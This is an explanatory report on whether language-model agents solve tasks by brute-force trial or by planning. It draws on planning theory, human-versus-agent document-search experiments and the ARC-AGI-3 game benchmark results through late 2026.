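# Brute-force search and planning in language-model agents

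## What separates trying many actions from following a plan?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies use such agents to fix software, search documents and operate other programs, and researchers test them on games. An agent can reach its goal by brute-force search, trying many actions until something works, with little idea of what each will do. Or it can follow a plan, which is an ordered set of actions or subgoals that it chose before acting because it expected them to reach the goal. There is conflicting evidence about whether today's agents mainly use brute-force search or follow plans.

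### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model tools and controls what information it keeps between steps. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

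Documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a small job of this kind. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the code and the test file, edits the code, runs the tests again, sees all three pass and reports that it has finished. The agent takes five actions: two test runs, two file reads and an edit. An action (or step) is one call to a tool or one move in an environment, so the model's private reasoning between actions does not count. The full record of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. The test suite serves as a verifier, a check that shows whether a result is correct.

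The loop doesn't require the agent to work this way. In the same harness, a model could change a line more or less at random, run the tests, undo the change and try another line. With a short file and quick tests, it might well succeed, and its trajectory would end with the same three tests passing.

### What counts as a plan

Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has exact terms for the difference. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use its standard definition, in which a planning task is a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩:

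- S is the set of states the world can be in. For the login code, a state is one possible content of all the project's files.
- A is the set of actions, for instance all possible edits.
- γ is the transition function: γ(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Where γ(s, a) has no value, the action is not applicable, as with an edit to a line that does not exist.
- s₀ is the starting state, the code as the agent finds it.
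- G is the set of goal states, here all versions of the code that pass the tests.

A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It is executable if each action aₜ is applicable in state sₜ₋₁, where sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). It is valid if it is executable and the last state sₙ is in G.

The main difference between blind trial and planning is that planning requires γ, or some approximation to it, because the agent has to work out where an action leads before taking it. Blind trial requires only that the agent can act and can recognise the goal when it reaches it. An approximation to γ is a world model, the agent's internal account of how its environment responds to actions.

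*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lectures for a planning textbook, lists the assumptions behind the classical definition: a finite world that changes only when the one actor in it acts, no uncertainty, and a full view of the current state. Most real settings break some of these assumptions. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the language-model agent as acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each possible result of an action has a probability and the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. For example, a coding agent that has opened two files out of a thousand has seen only part of the state.

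An agent can plan before acting or while acting. In the offline setting of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a system reads a description of the task and must return a complete plan. In their online setting, it acts step by step and can use calls that only inspect the world and calls that change it. They prove that the online setting is never harder than the offline one if the agent can look up the full description and has enough calls left, because it can then fetch the description, work out a whole plan privately and carry it out. Under those conditions, the environment does not explain why a model does worse online than offline.

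Plans can also fail during execution. Nau describes a service robot with a five-action plan for fetching an object from another room. The door may be locked, the robot may end up in the wrong room, or somebody may have moved the object. The simplest procedure in Nau's lectures, Run-Plan, carries out the plan without changing it. Run-Lookahead makes a plan, performs only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Run-Lazy-Lookahead follows its plan until a quick simulation predicts that it will fail, which saves planning time but can miss a better plan that has since become possible. Language-model agents have versions of all these procedures. In *PreFlect* (2026), for example, the agent can call for a new plan whenever progress stalls or the old plan proves infeasible.

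How often a language-model agent should replan is an open question. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B replan at various fixed intervals in a graph-search puzzle and in Crafter, a survival game on a grid. An intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning. They argue that each new plan takes extra text and time and also adds noise, since an agent that keeps replacing mediocre plans backtracks and switches between subgoals. But an existing plan becomes less useful as the surroundings change. *PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for a trained Llama-3.1-8B in BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, where replanning every five steps instead of every step cut the success rate by 14.96% and made the runs longer. The PilotRL model was trained with an update at every step, which probably favours that setting.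 Both results come from models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

### From blind trial to full plan

Agents fall on a range from blind trial to full planning. In blind trial, only chance or a fixed order determines the next action. A coding agent that edits only the files named in the error message is doing guided trial, because it has narrowed the candidates but still does not know what an edit will do. Step-by-step reaction is closer to planning, since the agent reads each result and then takes the action that looks best. An agent with a full plan sets out its steps in advance, such as reproducing the fault, tracing the wrong value to the function that produces it, repairing that function, and rerunning the tests.

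Step-by-step reaction is the hardest of these to classify, because an agent can have a sensible reason for each move and still get nowhere. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a greedy policy. In state s, the agent picks the action a with the highest local score r̂(s, a, γ(s, a)), which rates only that step and ignores what follows. Patching the line where a program crashes may score well even when the bad value came from somewhere else. They say planning requires the agent to simulate what follows from each candidate action, let those later outcomes change its choice of first action, and commit to little at a time so that it can revise. As a modelling assumption, they also treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in language models as greedy in this sense. However, a model may consider later consequences in its private reasoning before it names an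 action, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The number of actions an agent takes does not determine where it falls on this range. In an unknown environment, an agent has no γ to plan with until it has acted, so any competent agent explores (acts to learn something new) before it exploits (acts on what it already knows). *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mail robot with a parcel for a building it has never entered. The robot can try one office after another, or it can first read the building directory to learn where to go, a detour that no shortest route would include. With 100 equally likely offices, trying doors takes about 50 visits on average, while reading the directory takes one.

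They report a similar contrast from a preliminary experiment with a number-guessing version of the word game Wordle. An agent designed to weigh expected information against expected loss first tested all the unknown digits, then looked for the right combination. Its early guesses could look wasteful to someone who counted only wrong answers.

### Why it pays to keep partial progress

The number of attempts an agent needs depends greatly on whether it keeps what earlier steps achieved or revealed, so that later choices start from there. Suppose an environment offers 4 actions at every step, and exactly one sequence of 12 actions reaches the goal. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences of that length, and an agent that learns only whether a whole sequence succeeded may have to try them all.

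If the agent can recognise two subgoals on the way, such as a door opening after step 4 and another after step 8, it can search one part of the route at a time. It tries up to 4⁴ = 256 short sequences to open the first door, another 256 to open the second, and 256 more to reach the goal. The worst case is 3 × 4⁴ = 768 attempts, about 22,000 times fewer than without the subgoals. The only change in the agent's method is that it keeps each short sequence that worked. It still uses brute force within each part, and at the start it understands its surroundings no better than before.

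The agent can keep its progress in the world or in memory. If every attempt can begin at the last open door, 768 attempts of 4 actions come to 3,072 actions. If every failure sends the agent back to the start but it remembers the moves that opened the doors, it has to replay them, and the total rises to 256 × 4 + 256 × 8 + 256 × 12 = 6,144 actions, which is still manageable. If it also forgets the moves, each random attempt again has one chance in 16,777,216 of succeeding. Language-model agents can forget in this way because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record grows too long, the harness in Bolin's account replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent may have to relearn any lesson that version leaves out.

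The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made this argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which treats problem solving as selective trial and error guided by signs of progress. One of his examples is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which has 100¹⁰ possible combinations. If the safe is defective and clicks whenever a single dial is right, it can be opened in about 500 tries on average. Another example has two makers of 1,000-part watches who are often interrupted by phone calls. One has to start over each time, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and loses only the one in progress.

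Software faults also have natural subgoals, but an agent may not notice them, and a subgoal it doesn't notice saves it no attempts. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents must discover and repair a bug in a running program, divides each trajectory into reaching the faulty feature, triggering the failure, finding the cause, repairing it, and keeping nearby features intact. In October 2026, averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of trajectories reached the faulty feature, 43.8% found the cause and 41.0% produced a working repair. Agents that found the cause nearly always fixed it. Some failed earlier because they saw signs of the fault and misread them. In one task the symptom was an empty sidebar. GPT-6 Astra reached it and moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 concluded that this was intended because the existing tests expected it.

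### Three places where an agent can search

The trials described so far all take place in the environment, where each one uses up an action and may cause lasting changes. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, notes that the harness can undo file edits from saved copies but not actions on remote systems such as databases. Trial and error is therefore a reasonable method for editing files but a risky one for acting on remote systems.

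An agent can also search in its reasoning, by considering several courses of action and discarding most of them before acting. Some systems build this search into the harness. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes one such method, Tree of Thoughts, in which a conventional search program keeps the list of partial solutions and decides which to extend, while the model proposes next steps and may estimate how promising they are. This search can fail if the model mispredicts what a tool will do. *Lookahead-R* (2026) addresses this with a separate predictor that estimates whether a tool call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be, without making the call.

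Finally, the model can write a program that does the searching. An ordinary computer can easily run through all 16,777,216 sequences in the example above if the program contains the right rules. The whole run counts as one action in the trajectory. *D-World* (2026) applies this idea to robots. The model writes candidate movements, runs them in a simulated copy of the scene, inspects the motions and contacts, and writes better candidates before the real robot moves.

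Search in reasoning or in a program can be as exhaustive as trying actions in the environment. Classical planners are themselves search programs. But this kind of search works only with a usable account of γ, the function that determines which state each action leads to, and it produces a plan, so the agent takes only a few actions in the environment, all chosen in advance. Anyone who claims that an agent "uses brute force" therefore has to specify whether the trials took place in reasoning, in a program, or in the environment.

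### Signs that separate trial from planning

Researchers cannot observe a model's plan directly, so they look at its behaviour. What an agent does after a failure is often the most informative part of a trajectory. If the agent is trying actions blindly, its next attempt has no particular relation to the last. An agent following a plan expected a certain result, and the failure shows which part of that expectation was wrong, so its next action should test or repair that part. Wang and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 8B recovered from an early wrong turn when answering questions by moving through a graph of facts. It rarely recovered when it chose each step by its local score, but recovered much more often with simulated lookahead.

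Another sign is that the agent reuses what it has learned, which an experimenter can test by setting a second task in the same surroundings. An agent that worked out how the doors operate should need fewer actions the second time, but one that only found a sequence that opened them has little to reuse if the route changes.

Varying the step limit gives a more quantitative test. One 4-step part of the earlier example has 256 possible sequences. An agent that tries them in random order without repeats succeeds with probability k/256 after k attempts, so going from 64 to 128 attempts raises its chance of success from 25% to 50%. An agent with a correct plan fails at any limit below 4 actions, succeeds at 4, and gains nothing from more. An agent that has to explore first lies in between, with a success rate that climbs while it is learning and then levels off. The test has to compare success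 rates across a range of limits, because all three agents fail if the limit is too tight. In Anthropic's login example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

An agent that plans should also be able to state in advance what it will do and what it expects to happen. Codex has a tool for recording a plan, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes a plan before it edits any source files. A written plan is weak evidence by itself, since a model can write a plausible one and then ignore it. For this reason, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compute all their measures from checked plans and actions, not from the model's own explanations. A prediction is harder to fake because it can be checked against the result. In *D-World*, the model gives the probability that each movement will have the expected effect, and the system then compares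 the predicted motion with the measured one.

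## Do agents need more steps than people to find the same answer?

In document search, the best agents of late 2025 needed more queries than people to reach the same accuracy. How many more depends on what counts as a step, and a higher count alone does not show that an agent searched by brute force. The main evidence comes from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (March 2026), in which Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues gave people and agents the same questions and search engine. They concluded that the best agents "rely on brute-force search to compensate for weak strategic planning".

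### The document-search experiment

The MADQA benchmark has 2,250 questions that human annotators wrote on 800 PDF files, which total 18,619 pages. The files include tax filings, menus, arrest reports and product brochures. One question asks for the total excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No file covers the whole period, so the searcher has to find the 2018 and 2019 reports and add up the figures. But 82.7% of the questions need only one piece of evidence.

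People and agents answered the same 500 test questions. To choose them, the researchers ran 16 models on the full benchmark and reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that at most 10% of the models had solved. This probably lowers the agents' scores a little relative to people's, because the researchers didn't select any questions for being hard for people.

The search engine ranks pages with BM25, a standard keyword formula that favours pages containing the rarer words of the query. It also accepts exact phrases, wildcards and operators such as AND and NOT. After each search, the agent receives images of the five best-matching pages, then searches again or answers. The agent has ten turns and must answer on the last, so it can make at most nine searches.

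### Accuracy and first queries

The best agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, the same as people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80.6% and GPT-5 reached 77.7%. Although people and Gemini had the same accuracy, people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. They had the same outcome on the other 393 of the 500 questions (79%), but two searchers this accurate would agree on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for people and Gemini and about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. Choosing the correct answer whenever either people or Gemini had found it would have scored about 93%.

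People who were given the right pages scored 99.4%. Borchmann and colleagues infer that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck, but their breakdown of human errors complicates this. When people had to search, they missed the right document on 2.2% of questions and found the document but not the page on another 4.6%. On 9.4%, they found the right page and still answered wrongly. One person, asked which trousers a dress code did not allow, listed the ones it allowed. Such mistakes almost disappeared when people didn't have to search, so searching seems to have taken up their attention as well as their time.

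The widest gap between people and agents came at the start. People answered about 50% of the questions correctly with their first query, and Gemini about 12%. The gap in finding the right document was much smaller, with the first query returning it on about 80% of questions for people and about 70% for Gemini. So on many questions Gemini had the right document after one search but had not yet given a correct answer. It may have needed another page, or it may have searched again to check. Part of the gap in correct answers therefore probably reflects when each searcher chose to stop. Gemini's first query was also unusually good for an agent. Most of the other agents missed the document with their first query on 250 to 380 of the 500 questions, compared with 118 for people.

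### Whether the agents searched blindly

Gemini, the search agent that matched people, could retrieve at most 45 pages in nine searches of five pages each, or 0.24% of the collection. An agent that drew 45 pages at random would find a particular page about once in 400 questions. Gemini answered more than four questions in five, so its queries must have contained a good deal of information about where the answer was. The summary on the conference page for *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes many agents as "blindly brute-forcing their way through hundreds of pages", but that cannot be true of Gemini.

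Gemini's accuracy climbs steeply as the step limit rises, then levels off near 80%. This pattern also suggests something other than blind trial, since it is expected of an agent that explores before it answers. By the fourth or fifth query, the best agents had nearly caught up with people in the share of documents found.

The agents differed most in what they did after a failed search. The researchers converted each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between consecutive queries, 1 − cos(qᵢ, qᵢ₊₁), over each search. A distance near 0 means the agent asked for almost the same thing again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its queries most, with an average of 0.38, while the small model GPT-4.1 Nano barely changed them, at 0.10. Agents that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate.

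A large change between queries doesn't prove that an agent has a plan, because random queries would also differ a lot. Finding the right document is better evidence, because random queries would rarely find it. When the first query failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro found the document later in more than 90% of cases, close to the 97% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 56% and GPT-4.1 Nano in 12%. The strongest agents, like the people, were therefore doing what this report earlier called guided trial. Borchmann and colleagues write that agents often persist with minor rewordings of a failed query, but their data support this much better for the weaker models than for the two strongest.

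### Measuring whether extra effort pays off

The study also measured effort calibration, which is whether an agent spends its extra steps on tasks where they lead to success. The method sorts the N tasks from least to most effort. Let yⱼ be 1 if the agent solved the j-th task in this order and 0 if it failed, and let ȳ be its overall success rate. The running total

Dₖ = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (yₖ − ȳ), with D₀ = 0,

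rises over stretches where the agent does better than its average and falls where it does worse. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this total, K = max Dₖ − min Dₖ.

Suppose an agent solves four of six tasks, so ȳ = 2/3. Each success adds 1/3 to the total and each failure subtracts 2/3.

- If the four tasks with the least effort succeed and the last two fail, D runs 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33, 0.67, 0, and K = 1.33.
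- If the order is success, failure, success, success, failure, success, D runs 0, 0.33, −0.33, 0, 0.33, −0.33, 0, and K = 0.67.

In the first case, all the extra effort went into tasks the agent failed. In the second, long attempts succeeded about as often as short ones.

People scored 14.6 on the MADQA test set, and the agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2. Snowflake, the data company behind the benchmark, interprets this in its blog post about the study, *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026), as evidence that people allocate effort rationally and agents do not. The paper notes more cautiously that a low score can mean either that an agent stops at the right time or that its success does not vary with effort. For example, an agent that took exactly five steps on every question would score low even though it never judged when to stop.

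The statistic also depends on accuracy. Its highest possible value is N·p·(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and an agent reaches it when all its successes come before its failures. The table compares several scores with this maximum for 500 questions. One system, a recursive language model (RLM), writes code to go through the collection instead of using the search engine.

| Searcher | Accuracy | Kuiper value | Highest possible | Share of maximum |
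|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 14.6 | 73.2 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, search agent | 82.2% | 25.8 | 73.2 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, search agent | 80.6% | 35.1 | 78.2 | 45% |
| GPT-5, search agent | 77.7% | 52.6 | 86.6 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, RLM | 73.8% | 22.9 | 96.7 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini, search agent | 66.9% | 73.2 | 110.7 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, search agent | 19.5% | 28.6 | 78.5 | 36% |

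GPT-4.1 Nano has a lower Kuiper value than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it failed four in five questions and gave no answer to 48.2%, so the lower value does not mean it is better at judging when to search. The Kuiper value is therefore informative mainly for comparing searchers with similar accuracy, such as people and the Gemini search agent.

Even there, the interpretation is uncertain. If success were unrelated to effort, 500 questions at 82.2% accuracy would still give an average value of about 10, because successes and failures fall unevenly by chance. The human score of 14.6 is not far above that. One likely reason is that more than half of people's errors were misreadings of the right page, which can happen after one search or after six. An agent that cannot find the page keeps searching before it fails, so its failures are concentrated in the long searches.

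The agents' instructions encouraged this by saying that the answer was definitely in the documents and telling the model to try different terms if a search returned nothing. An unanswered question also scored zero, and extra searches did not lower accuracy, so it made sense to keep going even when success had become unlikely. A high Kuiper value does show that the agent spends the operator's money most heavily on questions it gets wrong. But a test of whether the agent could have recognised when further searching was unlikely to help would need to reward stopping early.

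### What counts as one step

A human query in this experiment could include more work than an agent's search. After one query, a person could open a document and page through all of it. The agent saw only the five pages each search returned, and had to search again to see the page after any of them. A person who made one query and read thirty pages therefore counted as faster than an agent that made three queries and saw fifteen.

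The results by question type fit this explanation. On questions whose evidence lay on several pages of the same document, where paging helps most, people scored 79.6% and Gemini scored 66.8%. On questions that drew on different documents, people scored 72.0% and Gemini scored 73.0%. People had a tool the agent lacked for following a long document, though they may also be better at it for other reasons.

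This objection applies less to the calibration result. When the researchers measured human effort by time, which includes all the paging, instead of by queries, the Kuiper value was 12.5, even lower than before. The three RLM systems scored between 21.2 and 30.8 by the same measure. People's accuracy fell as they spent longer, from 86% on questions that took under a minute to 68% on those that took more than ten.

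Snowflake states that agents had to work roughly five times as hard as people, because they needed up to nine rounds of search where people typically needed one or two. This compares the maximum for agents with the typical number for people, so it does not mean that agents used five times as many queries on an average question. An agent's query is also faster than a person's. The median human answer took two minutes, and operators concerned about delay or cost would have to compare those directly.

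The ten-turn limit also affects the comparison. With a limit of three or fewer steps, Gemini 3 Pro does worse than both people and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it leads when the limit is high. A search that failed after nine queries might have succeeded after fifteen if the limit had allowed it. Because the agent must answer on its last turn, forced guesses collect at the high-effort end of the ordering, which probably raises the agent's Kuiper value.

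Step counts are even harder to compare across different harnesses. *VELD-QA* (October 2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, runs several systems on the same model, GPT-5.4. It keeps the MADQA search agent's limit of ten calls but allows another system, DocAgent, 23 model calls per question. A third, DocLens, runs eight navigators over the document and then chooses among eight candidate answers. Counting all of this as one attempt would miss a good deal of trial and error, so the benchmark calculates cost from the text processed in every call.

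### Models released since

The newest model in the MADQA comparison, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the comparison with people describes systems about a year old. The leading models of late 2026 may search quite differently. Newer models were not always more efficient, however. GPT-5.2 was less accurate as a search agent than GPT-5 from August 2025 (67.8% against 77.7%) and had a higher Kuiper value (64.8 against 52.6).

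In August, Navarro (2026) announced in *How Progress Agentic RAG Reached #1 on the Snowflake MADQA Leaderboard* that a commercial system from the software company Progress had taken first place for accuracy. Navarro credits better document preparation, automatic rephrasing of queries and a graph of how concepts in the files are related. These could all reduce the number of searches, but Navarro gives no step counts or Kuiper values, and the accuracy ranking doesn't show whether the system searched less.

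Researchers who study web-research agents have also begun to report effort alongside accuracy. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (August 2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult factual questions. It reports each agent's number of search calls, its recall (the share of the relevant documents it found), and its selectivity (how few retrieval steps it wasted on irrelevant documents). Selectivity is a more direct test of wasteful search than a step count, because two agents that each make twenty searches can differ greatly in how much of their reading is useful.

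### When more searching is what the task needs

Long searches mostly failed in MADQA, but *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a travel-booking benchmark, found nearly the opposite. Agents planned trips to US national parks for a simulated user, with a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. The user set conditions, such as a budget, and also asked for the best trip of its kind, such as the cheapest. The researchers could enumerate every combination in the database, so they knew how each proposed trip ranked among all those that met the conditions.

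Commercial models met the conditions in 70–90% of the 281 tasks, but only 20–60% of their trips, depending on the model, ranked near the top. The strongest models fell short because they stopped too soon. They rarely made invalid tool calls, so clumsy tool use does not explain the gap. Qin and colleagues counted each agent's distinct valid tool calls and the distinct offers it retrieved. They found that stronger models had more of both, and that success rose with the amount of information gathered.

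The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks end differently. Someone looking for a fact can stop on finding it, so a long search is usually a sign of trouble. When the task is to find the cheapest trip, there could always be a cheaper offer than the best one found so far, and more searching can only improve on it. A short search may then reflect carelessness rather than good planning.

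However, more searching did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision, rarely made more than 30 distinct calls, and when it did, it found a near-optimal trip less often. It may have struggled to compare so many offers, or the tasks that needed long searches may have been harder.

A case study in the same work illustrates deliberate sampling. The researchers played the user and asked for the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August 2025. GPT-5 looked up the days of the week and chose departures from Tuesday to Friday because it predicted lower prices then, which reduced the possible start dates from 27 to 15. It then sampled dates from early, middle and late August. The prediction was right, since midweek trips were cheaper on average in this database. GPT-5 still searched by trial, because it had to look up the prices,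 but it used the prediction to choose which dates to try.

Claude Sonnet 4 tried only 5 and 12 August, gave no reason for choosing them, and booked hotel dates that did not match the flights. Both dates are Tuesdays, which also fits GPT-5's midweek rule, so the two searches alone don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 was following a rule. GPT-5 searched more widely and stated what it expected to find. This example shows that GPT-5 could search by a deliberate rule in 2025, but it is a single request in which the user had asked both agents to explain their method, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 did so unprompted.

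Letting the agent write programs had opposite effects in the two benchmarks. In COMPASS, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code to call the booking tools, the share of its trips that ranked in the best 10% rose from 57% to 66%, and it stayed accurate even when it searched extensively. In MADQA, the RLM version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed over 270 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 70.5%, ten points below the same model with the simple search tool. The RLM version cost $850 and the simple search version $45, according to the slides for the researchers' conference talk, *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (2026).

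The kind of material being searched probably explains this. A booking database stores prices and dates in fixed fields, so a short program can compare thousands of offers exactly, with little computation. Text from scanned forms and newspaper pages has no such fields, so exhaustive search takes much more computation because the program has to call a language model repeatedly to interpret the text.

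## Do agents need more moves than people in games they have never seen?

Until mid-2026, language-model agents could hardly play games they had never seen. Since September 2026, the best ones have needed fewer moves than a typical person who wins, at least when the harness preserves their reasoning from one move to the next. The main evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Neither people nor agents know the rules of these games at the start, so they have to explore before they can plan, whereas in document search both already knew what a search engine does.

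### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. It has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning.

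Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called g50t in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to choose that path so that the ghost will later hold a switch open.

Only commands that reach the game count as actions here, so an agent can make any number of tool calls between moves. The count includes the moves a player uses to learn the rules as well as those that carry out a solution. The foundation chose to measure action efficiency partly because doing so penalises systems that blindly try many options.

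Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and tests commercial models on 55 of them. It calls these 55 semi-private, because a model company's servers have to receive the games during a test.

### Keeping out random play

ARC Prize previewed six games in the summer of 2025, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that some of them "could be brute-forced without reasoning". The winning entry, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network, not a language model. It learned which actions changed the picture and then favoured those. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned what it could click on. In all, it completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, while another entry completed 12 levels in 278,158. For comparison, the organisers plotted human play on a scale that ended at 600 actions per game, although some people needed more.

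For the full benchmark, the designers screened every game with automated random play. In a first run of up to 50,000 steps, the random player was not supposed to beat any level. In a second run of up to a million steps, it was allowed to beat only the first level. Another program mapped the states a player could reach and estimated how often random moves would lead to a win, which the designers limited to one in 10,000 attempts.

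The screening was less strict for first levels, which serve as tutorials. On the first level of the game ls20, a random player wins once in 355 attempts. The screening also tested only uninformed play. StochasticGoose won the preview with guided trial and error, which the scoring has to account for.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent's score for that level is

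S = min((h/a)², 1.15).

An agent that completes a level in the same number of actions as the baseline scores 100%. An agent that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that doesn't finish the level scores zero.

The foundation's paper prints the formula as min(1.15, h/a)², which would allow scores up to 132%, but the correct maximum is 115%, as the paper's text states. ARC Prize's current documentation also has a maximum of 1.15, and Fox and colleagues, who used the official scorer, give the formula stated earlier in this report. *VISTA* (2026), which tested another harness on the public games, describes the same formula in words. An agent reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline and earns nothing extra for using half as many. The score is therefore a poor measure of how far an agent is ahead of people.

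To save money, the foundation stops an official run once the agent has used five times the human move count on a level. The slowest possible success therefore scores 4%, and an agent that would have needed ten times the human count scores zero instead of 1%.

Later levels count for more, because chance can help a player through the first one. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. The first level contributes about 5% of the game's score and the last about 29%. An agent that finishes all six levels with twice the human move count scores 25%, while one that plays the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. A middling score can therefore mean that an agent finished every level slowly or that it finished only half of them efficiently.

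An agent can score 100% on a game without matching human efficiency on every level. If it earned 115% on each of the first five levels of a six-level game, it could take 26% more actions than people on the last level and still score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, however, describes 100% as beating every level with at least the efficiency of the human baseline.

### From below 1% to 100%

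When the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% at the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

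In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best scores as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness for each score. It lists the higher score for GPT-6 Astra, so the later scores may also come from the Provider Adapter.

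| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.4% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not stated | 72.4% |
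| September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not stated | 96.4% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0% |

Three companies therefore had models close to the maximum by November, but many other recent models scored far lower. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and in October Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

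Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The news site TNW, which had made this comparison itself, explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures come from different tests. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier.

### What the harness changed

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

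| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

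In the standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much the model thinks, although the lowest setting doesn't fit this pattern. In the Provider Adapter, the amount of thinking makes almost no difference. This is probably because a model in the standard harness has to work the game out again before every move, and more thinking helps it do so.

ARC Prize's testing policy is to publish a single run rather than an average. This would normally be a weakness, since Fox and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent varied a good deal. But six Provider Adapter runs between 96.7% and 99.9% amount to a fair replication. They also suggest that the small differences among the leading models in November mean little.

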